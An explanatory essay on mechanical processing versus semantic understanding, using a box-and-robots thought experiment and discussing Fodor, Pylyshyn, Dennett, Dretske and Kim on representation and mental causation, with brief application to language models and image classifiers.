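# Mechanical Processing and Semantic Understanding: The Robot-and-Box Contrast

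## A box, a robot and a written instruction

The robot-and-box contrast distinguishes mechanical responses from responses to meaning. When someone pushes a cardboard box, how far it slides depends on physical forces, not on whether the person meant a greeting, a threat or nothing at all. A robot that receives an order to stop may halt because of what the order means, or because its builder wired the brakes to a particular string of letters. In the second case, the robot is more like the box than it seems.

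How to tell these cases apart is a question for the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. It now comes up often about language models, the neural networks that predict text and, after further training, follow instructions. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether such models understand what they read and write, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The contrast is an illustration, not an established test, but it makes the disagreement easier to analyze.

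### Three systems in a warehouse aisle

Picture a warehouse aisle with three things in it. One is a ten-kilogram cardboard box resting on the concrete. The other two are wheeled robots, identical from the outside, each rolling toward the far end with a camera on the front and a standing job: keep going unless somebody gives the order to halt. In one of them, which can go by the name of the letter-matcher, a program searches every camera image for the letters S, T, O, P in a row and brakes if it finds them. The other, the reading robot, works out what a note is telling it to do and does that. (How any machine could manage this is most of the difficulty. For the moment, suppose that it can.)

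Each of the three receives a push, a note saying "Stop", the same order in French, and a note saying "Do not stop".

| | Push | "Stop" | "Arrêtez-vous" | "Do not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | slides | stays put | stays put | stays put |
| Letter-matcher | lurches, rolls on | halts | rolls on | halts |
| Reading robot | lurches, rolls on | halts | halts | rolls on |

School mechanics covers everything the box does. If the coefficient of friction between cardboard and concrete is 0.3, friction can resist a push of up to about 29 newtons (0.3 × 10 kg × 9.8 m/s²). A push of 40 newtons leaves a net force of about 11 newtons, and the box accelerates at about 1.1 metres per second squared. The calculation does not include the pusher's intentions. The meaning of a note makes no difference either, because a sheet of paper on the lid adds about five grams whatever is written on it. "Do not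 stop" takes more ink than "Stop", so a sensitive enough balance could distinguish the two notes, but only by the weight of the ink.

It is harder to notice that the letter-matching robot doesn't understand the instruction. Suppose the warehouse staff all speak English and always write "Stop". The robot then halts every time it should, possibly for years, and anybody watching would say that it understands the order. But if a French colleague writes the note in French, the robot keeps going. It would also brake for "Do not stop" and "Stopwatches, aisle 4".

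Real programs have worked this way. Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, imagine a conversation with something like Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's chat program of the 1960s. The user complains that the program never takes out the trash, the program offers to do it, the user accepts, and the program agrees. The trash stays where it is, because the program has only a template that answers "You never X" with "Would you like me to X?" Cohen and Beal call the effect on the user a semantic illusion. The input and output both mean something to the user, who therefore assumes that the input meant something to the machine.

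The reading robot would need to do much more. It would have to treat "Stop", "Arrêtez-vous" and "That's far enough" alike, though they have almost nothing in common on paper. It would have to recognize that "not" reverses an order even when the rest of the wording stays the same. It would also have to work out whom a note addresses, since it should not brake for a "Stop" meant for the forklift behind it. The robot would still be subject to mechanics, so a shove would make it lurch just as it makes the box slide.

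### Semantic and non-semantic properties

A *condition* is anything a system's response depends on. It can be an input such as a note, a state of affairs such as a wet floor, or a clause in a rule. A *non-semantic property* is one that a thing has regardless of what it means, such as mass, shape, voltage or spelling. A *semantic property* is one that a thing has because of what it means, such as being true, being about rain or being an order.

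The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1980), in an essay reprinted in *Mind Design*, gave truth, reference and meaning as examples of semantic properties and admitted that nobody knew how to complete the list. He called an operation formal if it can be specified without mentioning any semantic properties. Such an operation works on the "shapes" of symbols. His example is a program by Terry Winograd that followed typed instructions to arrange blocks and answered questions about what it had done. Fodor described it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as though they did. The program ran just as well, because the truth of its stored descriptions did not affect how it ran.

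This is awkward for the reading robot, whose camera delivers brightness values rather than orders. If it sees the same image twice while in the same internal state, it will presumably do the same thing both times. That makes its response a *uniform response*, one that is the same whenever the non-semantic properties are the same. The box and the letter-matcher also respond uniformly, so what sets the box apart from the robot has to be how it groups its inputs. A system shows *meaning-invariance* when it responds alike to conditions that differ in form but mean the same, and *meaning-sensitivity* when it responds differently to conditions that look alike but differ in meaning in a way that matters to the task.

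The closest parallel to the warehouse example is probably a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, told in *Two Black Boxes* (1992). A wire joins box A to box B. Pressing one button on A makes a red light flash on B, and pressing the other makes a green light flash. Each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different pattern practically every time. Scientists open box B, find an ordinary computer and easily trace every step from string to light, but they cannot find anything that the strings that trigger the red light have in common. The builders then explain that one button sends an English sentence that is true according to A's database, the other sends one that is false according to it, and B checks the sentence against its own database. After that, anyone can compose a string that triggers the red light by writing down an obvious truth.

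Box B is nearly meaning-invariant, because true sentences turn on the red light however they are worded. It is also meaning-sensitive, because adding a "not" in the right place changes the light from red to green. Yet every step inside the box is formal. Dennett grants that some enormously long description of the red strings, purely in terms of bits, must exist, but he denies that it could replace the short description in terms of truth for anyone who wants to explain or predict the lights. The philosophers in the fable keep arguing about whether truth really causes the flash.

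### Three senses of "understand"

Does box B understand English? People who say yes and people who say no may simply mean different things by the verb.

Sometimes "understanding" means *reliable response*, or giving the right output for the input. Cohen and Beal describe this as a common working assumption in artificial intelligence, under which a robot that avoids bumping into walls counts as understanding its sensors. By that standard, the letter-matcher understood "Stop" as long as the staff kept to that one word. But the standard is easy to meet. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, points out that a lump of iron reliably sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. A trained parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things does better than the iron, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it doesn't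 know that a red thing is coloured or that a red thing can't be green all over.

The parrot lacks part of *flexible competence*, the ability to handle cases unlike the ones a system learned from. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) ties this ability to having a model of how a domain fits together, which yields competence that "travels beyond the cases through which it was acquired". For Brandom, the key ingredient is consequences. Suppose somebody clearing an attic finds red, yellow and green stickers on the boxes. At first the stickers reveal only that boxes with the same colour share some property. Once the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later, the stickers describe the boxes, because something now follows from each colour. Similarly, a robot with a flexible grasp of "Stop" could use the fact that its delivery will be late, or that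 a later "Carry on" cancels the order, whereas for the letter-matcher only braking follows from the note.

Scientists who study language draw a similar line between shallow and deep understanding. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) separates formal competence (mastery of the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using the language to do things in the world). The boundary is blurry because the patterns of a language carry a great deal of knowledge about the world, and researchers have not agreed on which kinds of meaning a system could learn from those patterns alone.

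*Conscious grasp* is the experience of getting the point, as when a sentence in a half-forgotten language suddenly makes sense. A creature can have experiences without having the competence. Brandom, writing about the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, distinguishes sentient creatures from artefacts that merely respond, and both from genuine observers, who know what they are reporting. The parrot presumably has experiences but is not an observer. It is much harder to say whether a machine could have the competence without the experience, and outward behaviour may not settle the question. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises John Searle's argument that a program could give a computer only the appearance of understanding language. If Searle is right, a behavioural test cannot establish real understanding either.

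### The test in symbols

Flexible competence is the sense that a tester can get at by passing notes. Let x and y be two notes, each taken together with its setting: who wrote it, and for whom. Write m(x) for the task-relevant meaning of x and f(x) for the system's response to it. The test then has two halves:

- **Meaning-invariance:** when m(x) = m(y), is f(x) = f(y)?
- **Meaning-sensitivity:** when m(x) and m(y) call for different responses, is f(x) ≠ f(y)?

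"Stop" and "Would you mind stopping?" differ in politeness, but they have the same task-relevant meaning for a robot that can only halt or roll on. The setting has to be part of x, because otherwise a "Stop" meant for this robot and a "Stop" meant for the forklift would be the same x, and no system could respond to them differently.

Suppose a tester writes 20 pairs of notes with the same meaning and 20 pairs with different meanings. The numbers that follow are invented. Among the same-meaning pairs, 6 have the word "stop" in both notes ("Stop" and "Please stop") and 14 have it in only one ("Stop" and "Arrêtez-vous"). Among the different-meaning pairs, 16 have it in both ("Stop" and "Do not stop") and 4 have it in only one ("Stop now" and "Start now"). The reading robot gets a few pairs wrong, perhaps those that use sarcasm.

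| Invented scores | Same meaning, same response | Different meaning, different response |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Letter-matcher | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reading robot | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The box gets a perfect score for meaning-invariance, better than the reading robot's, because it stays still however the instruction is worded. Adding the columns doesn't solve the problem, because the box then scores 20 out of 40 and the letter-matcher only 10.

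A system that ignores the notes and halts at random with probability p each time will respond alike to the two notes of a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², and differently with probability 2p(1 − p). These add up to 1 for any p, so such a system can raise its score on one half only by lowering its score on the other by the same amount. The box scores 1 and 0, and a coin-flipper scores about one half on each. Only a sum well above 1 suggests that responses depend on meaning, and the reading robot's is 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. The letter-matcher's sum of 0.5 is below 1 only because the tester chose pairs to defeat its rule. On notes from staff who only ever write "Stop" or "Go", it would score perfectly on both halves.

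Psychologists studying animals arrived at nearly the same two requirements. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld wrote in 1950 that the essence of concepts is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes". Wasserman (2016), in *Conceptualization in pigeons*, adopts this definition and adds that an animal should also carry its responses over to new items that it can tell apart from the old ones. Otherwise its success is only a "trivial failure to discriminate", a phrase that also describes the box fairly well. Wasserman's pigeons learned to sort photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys. They were right on 81% of the familiar pictures and 64% of new ones, where guessing would give 25%.

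Cats look like other cats, but "Stop" and "Arrêtez-vous" belong together without looking alike. Zentall, Wasserman and Urcuioli (2014) illustrate this kind of grouping in *Associative Concept Learning in Animals* with a chair, the spoken word "chair" and the written word CHAIR. The three share no physical resemblance, so a learner has to acquire the connection. The different-meaning pairs can be built with a method from *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* (Williams and Roop, 2025), in which students learned an invented geometric concept partly by seeing figures that each lacked exactly one essential feature. "Do not stop" is a similar near miss because it contains the word "stop" but is no longer an order to stop.

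The closest published forerunner of the two-part test for machines is probably *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018). Niu and Bansal made edits that should not change a dialogue program's response, such as replacing "bought a bike" with "purchased a bicycle", and edits that should, such as changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee". One program, DynoNet, had to work with a partner to find the entry their two private databases shared. It was very stable under rewording, so a test using only paraphrases would have suggested it was robust, but it was just as stable when the edits destroyed the meaning. Niu and Bansal concluded that it was ignoring everything in the messages except the names of database items.

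That bears on the view, defended in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), that paraphrase can show whether a model represents meaning. This is plausible for a system that produces good paraphrases, but even a box can give the same response to a sentence and its paraphrase.

A robot that braked for every "Do not stop" and rolled on at every "Stop" could still score 20 of 20 on both halves of the test, so the tester must also check that the responses are the right ones. It is also hard to change what a sentence means without changing how it looks. In one analysis in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewording that kept the meaning sometimes changed a model's internal states more than edits that altered the meaning. A careful tester would therefore change about the same amount of wording in both sets of pairs.

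### What a language model does with a note

A program called a tokenizer cuts the note into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For every token, the language model looks up a long list of numbers called a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "stop" changes when "Do not" precedes it. These intermediate values are the model's *activations*. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the output is complete. In a robot, that output might be a command to the brakes. Training adjusts the numbers that govern these steps, at first so that the model predicts text better and later so that it follows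 instructions. Every step is arithmetic, and so formal in Fodor's sense. The activations for "Stop" and "Arrêtez-vous" might still be close together, with those for "Do not stop" farther away, and researchers can check this by examining the activations directly.

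## Which properties a system can respond to

The reading robot has a sensor for brightness but none for orders. If it halts because a note is an order to halt, it needs some way to get from the brightness it detects to the fact that the note is an order. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Jerry Fodor argued that a system can respond to some properties just by having the right parts, but can respond to others only if it has *representations*, which are internal states that stand for something and can be wrong about it.

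### The argument from crumpled shirts

Light intensity figures in laws of nature. For example, a photocell's current rises by a predictable amount when more light falls on it. Fodor calls such properties *nomic*, from the Greek word for law. His example of a *nonnomic* property is being a crumpled shirt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that laws of nature apply to crumpled shirts, but no law applies to a thing because it is a crumpled shirt. A cotton shirt, for instance, burns because it is cotton, whether or not it is crumpled.

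Yet people notice crumpled shirts and remark on them. Fodor's explanation goes roughly like this:

1. If a system responds selectively to a property, some lawful connection explains how.
2. If the property is nomic, the connection can run straight through a detector, without any representation.
3. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, so no detector can pick it up directly.
4. People respond selectively to crumpled shirts all the same.
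5. The lawful connection must therefore run through an internal state that represents something as a crumpled shirt.

Few scientists would object to requiring a lawful connection, because without one the response would be luck. The claim about detectors is also easy to accept. Some single-celled creatures swim towards light, and biologists can explain this by the chemical changes that light causes in the cell, without supposing that the creature takes the water ahead to be bright.

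Which properties are nomic is more controversial. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings offer them, such as a surface that will bear their weight. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accepted that this would be possible if such properties were lawfully tied to patterns in the light, but denied that they were. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied in 1981 that there are "ecological" laws of this kind. There may be such laws for surfaces that can support a walking animal, but a law about crumpled shirts is harder to believe in.

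Most of the argument depends on the seemingly harmless premise that people respond selectively to crumpled shirts. This premise has to mean that people respond to the shirts as crumpled shirts, and not just to some pattern of light that crumpled shirts tend to produce.

If they do, the conclusion is attractive. The light delivers edges, colours and shading, and the viewer works out the rest from what they know about clothes. The resulting state can enter into laws even though the shirt's being crumpled cannot. Someone who notices a crumpled shirt and wants to mention it will, other things being equal, say "There's a crumpled shirt." If the thing turns out to be a pillowcase, that person was wrong about it. (What makes the state stand for shirts in the first place is a separate problem, for which Fodor had a separate theory.)

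Being an order to stop is a nonnomic property too, so Fodor's argument covers the reading robot. But it may also cover the letter-matcher. The letter S comes in hundreds of typefaces and in everyone's handwriting, and it doesn't appear in any law of physics. A letter-matcher that could recognize an S in any of these forms would represent letters by Fodor's criterion, yet it would still brake for "Do not stop". The criterion therefore separates systems that represent something from systems that represent nothing, and a system can meet it without grasping what a note means.

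### Pylyshyn's mystery box

Psychologists often recruit volunteers with posters. Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* that the meaning of the poster's sentences predicts who turns up, regardless of wording or layout. An unlimited number of posters with the same meaning would do, and they need not share any physical property that would explain the turnout.

Pylyshyn then imagines that somebody finds a box with wires coming out of it and records the signals. Among them are single spikes and double spikes. The double spike usually comes before the single one, and the order reverses only after one particular signal, a long-short pair sent twice. An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces the pattern, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. In fact, the box is transmitting English words in Morse code. The single spike is *e*, the double spike is *i*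 and the repeated long-short pair is *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". (Anyone who listened for long enough would also pick up "weird" and "seize".)

An investigator could discover this without opening the box, by getting it to transmit German or French. The pattern would disappear even though the wiring was unchanged. Pylyshyn concludes that the pattern comes from what the signals represent, not from the box's *architecture*, the fixed make-up that determines what the box can do.

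With people, the equivalent is to change what they believe or want. A response is *cognitively penetrable* if it then changes in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs and goals. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", most readers take "he" to be John. If they learn that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they take "he" to be Fred. Alcohol changes people's responses too, but it slows their reactions without giving them a reason to be slow.

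Pylyshyn used this test against a popular account of mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had asked people to memorize a map, picture it and shift their attention from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were farther apart, and most researchers concluded that the images themselves had something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn's subjects used a real map on which turning on one light turned off the others. They then pictured the map and pressed a button when they could "see" each place lit up. Distance no longer affected how long they took. Pylyshyn argues that the delays in Kosslyn's experiment came from what people know about looking across a picture.

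Some responses don't change when a person learns new information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them with a ruler, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes.

A response can involve representation without being penetrable, though, so penetrability is not a test for representation in general. According to Pylyshyn, mixing a light that looks yellow with one that looks red gives a light that looks orange, however each is produced. This is a law about how people represent colours, yet no belief can change it. Passing the test does not establish understanding either. The mystery box could be playing back a recording, in which case all the meaning comes from the people who chose the words and devised the code.

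### Do shirts drop out of the explanation?

Fodor's own account of how people spot crumpled shirts suggests an objection. If the process starts with edges and shading, then on each occasion some nomic properties of the light set it off. A scientist could explain each remark about a shirt by citing those properties, without mentioning shirts. The explanation would then not need the nonnomic property of being a crumpled shirt, which was supposed to require a representation.

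Fodor's best reply comes from his 1974 essay "Special Sciences". He accepts that every event studied by psychology or economics is also a physical event. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks the categories of these sciences look "wildly disjunctive" in the terms of physics. A payment can be a coin, a signature or a pulse in a cable, and the list is open-ended. Replacing "payment" with the list would lose the laws of economics. Similarly, crumpled shirts in every light, fabric and position have no simple optical property in common. Replacing "crumpled shirt" with an optical description therefore works for any one shirt but loses the generalization about all of them.

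*Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (Campbell, 1990) examines at length an example from Pylyshyn that makes the same point. A pedestrian sees a car skid into a pole, looks inside, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be 1. The prediction would also hold if the pedestrian had only heard the driver's cries. If the pedestrian's arm were in a cast, somebody else might dial instead. But if the pedestrian knew that a television crew was rehearsing a crash there, they would see the same scene and not call. In all these cases, whether anyone calls depends on whether the pedestrian believes somebody is in danger.

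Campbell is not convinced. In another of Pylyshyn's examples, Mary runs out of a burning building, and would do so whether she smelled smoke, heard the alarm or got a warning by telephone. Pylyshyn says she interprets all of these as signs of fire. Campbell answers that a psychologist could just as well say they all put the same formula in her head, without saying what the formula means. Saying only that Mary interprets each event as a sign of fire also doesn't explain why she does.

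Fodor's reply does show that "crumpled shirt" belongs in the best general explanation of what people do. That is weaker than his original claim, which was that a system *must* represent shirts in order to respond to them. The philosophers in Dennett's fable, still arguing about whether truth makes the light flash, face a similar difficulty. (Fred Dretske later tried to explain how a state's meaning could be a cause.)

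### How would anyone know?

Suppose a dog barks at crumpled shirts and ignores folded ones. If it is responding to irregular shadows, the property is nomic, or nearly so, and the dog needs no representation. If it is responding to crumpled shirts, Fodor's argument applies. But the difference between the two cases seems to be exactly whether the dog represents anything as a shirt. According to this objection, the criterion is circular, because nobody can apply it without first knowing what it was supposed to reveal.

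Fodor's best reply is that experiments can separate the two answers without assuming either. The experimenter can photograph folded shirts under lighting that gives them irregular shadows, and crumpled ones under light so flat that the shadows disappear. If the dog still barks only at the crumpled shirts, irregular shadows can't be the explanation. The experimenter then tests the next candidate, perhaps the outline of the cloth. If one simple property after another fails to explain the barking, the hypothesis that the dog represents shirts gains support the way any other hypothesis about something unseen does.

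This seems to answer the charge of strict circularity, but it gives Fodor only evidence, and he wanted a proof. There is always another combination of nomic properties to try, and some sufficiently complicated combination will fit every photograph the dog has seen. Cognitive penetrability helps a little, because one can show a person the television crew and watch the response change without first deciding how the person represents the scene. But calling what changed a belief already assumes that the person has representations.

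### Down to thermostats and paper clips

According to *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989), Fodor wrote his paper because he worried that without a principled place to stop attributing mental representations, there would be no good reason to deny them to paper clips. People represent things, and presumably so do chimpanzees, but it is tempting to go on to dogs, wasps and paramecia, and then to thermostats.

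Fodor replies with the distinction between nomic and nonnomic properties. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms and eventually opens a switch. Temperature is about as nomic as a property can be. Holding a candle under the strip turns off the heating in a freezing room, but we need not say that the thermostat has a false belief about the room. A paper clip is an even easier case, because it merely bends when somebody bends it.

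Machines that respond to nonnomic properties by simple means are a harder case for Fodor. Being a genuine one-euro coin depends on who minted it, and laws of nature don't involve mints. Yet a vending machine accepts euros and rejects buttons. Fodor could say that the machine is responding to weight, diameter and metal, since it would also accept a good counterfeit. But a good enough counterfeit also fools the shopkeeper, who presumably does represent coins. To treat the two differently, Fodor needs to show that the shopkeeper responds to more than the coin's look and feel, which again raises the problem of how anyone would know. Silvers thinks that the arguments for Fodor's distinction are "provocative", but that counterexamples leave them inconclusive.

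The dispute continues. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, a 2021 paper, contrasts two camps. Liberals count almost any sensory state that links a stimulus to behaviour as a representation, even if the behaviour is completely inflexible. Their opponents use the word only where it explains something that a plainer description of the same state cannot. Liberals would probably say that the thermostat has representations, while the stricter rule excludes it without appealing to laws of nature. On either view, the boundary may turn out to be gradual.

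### Two robots and a wasp

The writer Scott Alexander imagines a robot that sweeps its camera around as it moves and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot fires at yellow things instead and doesn't try to remove the lens, even though anyone watching it beforehand would say that it wanted to rid the world of blue things. Fodor's account handles this case easily, because an amount of blue light is a nomic property and the program compares it with a threshold. "Blue-minimizing" describes what the robot usually achieves, and only as long as nobody interferes with its camera.

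Alexander then adds a human-level intelligence that can observe all this but can't control the laser. It could work out that somebody had fitted a lens, but the robot would go on shooting yellow things. The robot would now have beliefs, but they wouldn't affect its firing, just as beliefs don't dispel the Müller-Lyer illusion. Penetrability is thus a property of particular responses. To find out whether meaning guides a machine's actions, a tester has to examine those actions, because intelligent conversation could come from a part of the machine that doesn't control them.

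Being an apple, unlike being blue, is a nonnomic property. In Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, the engineer Cindy Grimm describes a buyer who asked for a robot that can see an apple and pick it up. The developers deliver a camera that detects red pixels in a rough circle and a gripper that moves to the circle. On a table of red apples, the robot could easily meet a target of, say, 80% picked. But when someone walks past in a shirt with a hot-air balloon on it, the robot tries to drive its gripper through the person to get the balloon.

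Grimm explains how the robot works, so the property it responds to is known. The robot's behavior with the balloon also reveals this property, as would its behavior with a green apple. The error alone proves little, since people reach for wax apples. But a person who has bitten into one will leave the rest of the bowl alone, even though the fruit looks the same as before. The robot's design gives it no way to use such a discovery, so it would go back to the balloon every time.

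The wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal with the same limitation. In the version that Dean Wooldridge published in 1963 and that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again, and one wasp did this forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

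Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, reviewed the original observations and found that they were not so clear-cut. Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also wrote that wasps of the same species in another colony began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American species, and their wasp did the same on the fifth trial one day, the fifth the next, and the eighth on the last day. Wooldridge's probable source included the Peckhams' result immediately after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

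In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from a new position, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Brockmann thought that going back in was an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the burrow, and Walter Teschner found that some related wasps go in because they need the space to turn round.

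Even if a wasp never stopped repeating its inspection, we could infer little about representation, since a night watchman also checks the building every time he comes back. If the wasp did stop, that wouldn't prove it had realized anything, because its urge to go in might have worn off.

A different experiment in Keijzer's history seems more relevant. Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied a wasp that keeps several nests going at once. They gave it artificial plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. When the wasp made an inspection visit without bringing prey, it checked its larva and the remaining food, and what it found affected how much food it brought later that day and even the day after. The nest was out of sight by then, so the wasp must have retained something from its visit. The property of being a nest short of caterpillars is also unlikely to figure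 in a law of nature. This is much better evidence for a representation than the cricket test is against one, although a critic could still look for a simple cue, such as a smell, that triggers a lasting change in the wasp's behaviour.

### A trained image classifier

Engineers could now replace the apple robot's red-circle rule with an image classifier, a neural network that learns from millions of labelled pictures. Nobody programs it to look for red, and after training it can label new photographs of green apples, sliced apples and perhaps crumpled shirts. This raises the question of whether the classifier has crossed Fodor's line.

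An image classifier appears to respond to nonnomic categories, since it sorts pictures into groups such as apples and crumpled shirts. If it does respond to those categories, Fodor's argument implies that it has representations. But the objection that the explanation need not mention shirts is also strongest here, because the engineers have the entire calculation from pixels to label. Fodor can answer that a list of millions of numbers is no substitute for "it picks out apples", provided that the classifier does pick out apples. Grimm doubts that it does, because the training pictures mostly show apples in good light and from standard angles. A classifier may therefore fail in poor light or from an odd viewpoint, or accept something that merely looks like an apple. It would then be tracking the appearance of apples in typical photographs, which is a much subtler property than being a red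 circle but still not the property of being an apple.

More varied tests can narrow down which properties a system responds to. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turns a later set of Fodor's conditions, from 1998, into tests of whether a network has concepts. One checks whether the network consistently ties a concept to what it perceives. The paper treats passing its tests as necessary but not sufficient for having concepts. It also points out that two systems with the same internal representation can get different results if the functions that use it differ.

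A basic image classifier does less well on Pylyshyn's test. It takes in a picture and puts out a label, so no one can tell it that the fruit in the bowl is wax. Engineers can retrain it on pictures of wax fruit, but that changes the network's internal numbers, which is more like rewiring the mystery box than giving it a message in French. Its response to apples could therefore depend on a representation, as Fodor's criterion suggests, and still be cognitively impenetrable. If a language model accepts both pictures and text, however, a user can add the sentence "The fruit in this bowl is wax" and see whether the model still recommends eating it.

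## Whether meaning can make a causal difference

An engineer could explain why the reading robot stops without mentioning orders, just as the classifier's makers can explain its labels without mentioning apples. Light from the note changes voltages in the camera, which change voltages in the processor, which in turn apply the brakes. Nobody would find a meaning among these steps, or in a human brain, where cells pass electrical and chemical signals to other cells. If the physical steps are enough to stop the robot, it is hard to see what the meaning of the note could add.

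### The soprano and the exclusion argument

Fred Dretske illustrates meaning that has no causal effect with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. She may be pleading for her life, but the glass would still break if the sounds meant nothing. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he used the example in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) only as a contrast to the cases he was looking for, in which an effect does depend on what something means. He thought beliefs and desires had to be among those cases. He could not see why anyone would want to have them if they made no difference to what people do.

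The worry is that a belief is like the song. The song's pitch and loudness break the glass, and its meaning plays no part. A brain state's electrical and chemical properties move the muscles, and its meaning may play no part either.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a general argument for this kind of worry, usually called the exclusion argument. Let P be the physical state of the robot's processor just before it brakes, M the state of taking the note to be an order to stop, and E the braking. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

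1. P is a complete cause of E, because physical events never need help from anything non-physical.
2. M depends on P, in that M could not change unless P did, but M is not the same thing as P.
3. An event with one complete cause has no other cause at the same moment, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when two marksmen hit a target together.
4. M and P are not like the marksmen, because M comes along with P.
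5. So P causes E, and M does not.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, quote Kim, who asks why P can't "do all the work" that people credit to a higher-level state if that state arises from P.

One way out is to say that M is P. But then a robot with different circuits could never be in M, and neither could a person. Kim's main targets were the many philosophers who are unwilling to accept this consequence.

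Another reply is that a property can depend on something else and still have effects. *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* quotes John Searle's example of a piston, whose solidity depends entirely on its molecules but still makes a difference in the engine. This seems right about pistons, but a piston's solidity depends on what goes on inside the piston. The meaning of a note, or of a state in the robot, seems to depend partly on outside facts, such as which language the warehouse staff speak. Two robots could be identical atom for atom but differ in such facts, and they would still brake in the same way. *It Is What You Think* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who holds that molecule-for-molecule twins have the same mental powers to cause things, however different their surroundings.

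Meaning could therefore make no causal difference because the machine's parts already cause everything it does, which is Kim's problem, or because some of what fixes the meaning lies outside the machine, which is the problem the soprano example raises. The piston example helps with the first problem but not the second.

### Why the wiring is as it is

Dretske's answer starts by distinguishing two senses of "cause". A *triggering cause* sets a process off at a particular moment. A *structuring cause* explains why it is that process rather than another. *Beyond Mechanism* (Potter and Mitchell, 2025, *European Journal of Neuroscience*) uses the example of a car. Turning the key triggers the engine, but only because somebody wired the ignition to the starter.

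Dretske compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room has cooled to 68°F with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. Both explanations give a triggering cause. A different question is why the duke's belief that the queen has come in makes him stand up rather than whistle. Dretske thinks that people who ask for someone's reasons are always asking this second kind of question.

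Meaning can make a causal difference through learning. Suppose a certain state of a rat's brain, C, occurs when there is a bar in front of it. At first C has no particular effect on the rat's paws. Then the rat happens to press the bar and gets food. After enough repetitions, its brain has changed so that C causes pressing whenever the rat is hungry. If C had indicated a bare wall, pressing at the wall would have produced no food, and learning would not have connected C to the paws. What C indicated therefore helps to explain why C now causes pressing. The meaning of songs played no such part in making the glass brittle.

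Dretske's account is ingenious, but it places meaning's causal role in the past. An exact duplicate of the rat, assembled this morning, would press the bar just as readily, although it had never learned anything. Dretske can say that learning produced the original rat's wiring while copying produced the duplicate's, but this still doesn't give meaning a role in pushing the paw down today.

It is also unclear whether meaning did the structuring. During the rat's training, C was correlated with bars. A state that means "bar" can be mistaken, for instance when somebody paints a bar on the wall, but a correlation can't. So perhaps the correlation shaped the wiring, and a meaning that allows for error was the result. Dretske would probably not mind much, because he thinks the meaning comes from the correlation. But the claim that *meaning* is the structuring cause would then be less direct than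 it sounds.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* attacks the comparison between the duke and the thermostat. English uses "because" for both, but Dutch has more than one word. *Doordat* suits the thermostat, but it would suit the duke only if the queen's foot on the threshold set off a hidden needle in his chair. *Aangezien* suggests that somebody weighed up what to do, so it suits only the duke. The essay concludes that a reason is not a kind of cause. The difference in Dutch is real, but the two words might describe two kinds of cause, and the essay still needs to explain how the duke's reasons make him stand up.

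### Computers and borrowed meanings

On a loose reading of Dretske's account, even the letter-matcher responds to meaning. Its builder wired the brakes to the letters S, T, O, P because they spell an English order to halt. If "stop" had meant "hurry up", the builder would have chosen other letters. The word's meaning is therefore a structuring cause of the braking, even though the machine understands nothing.

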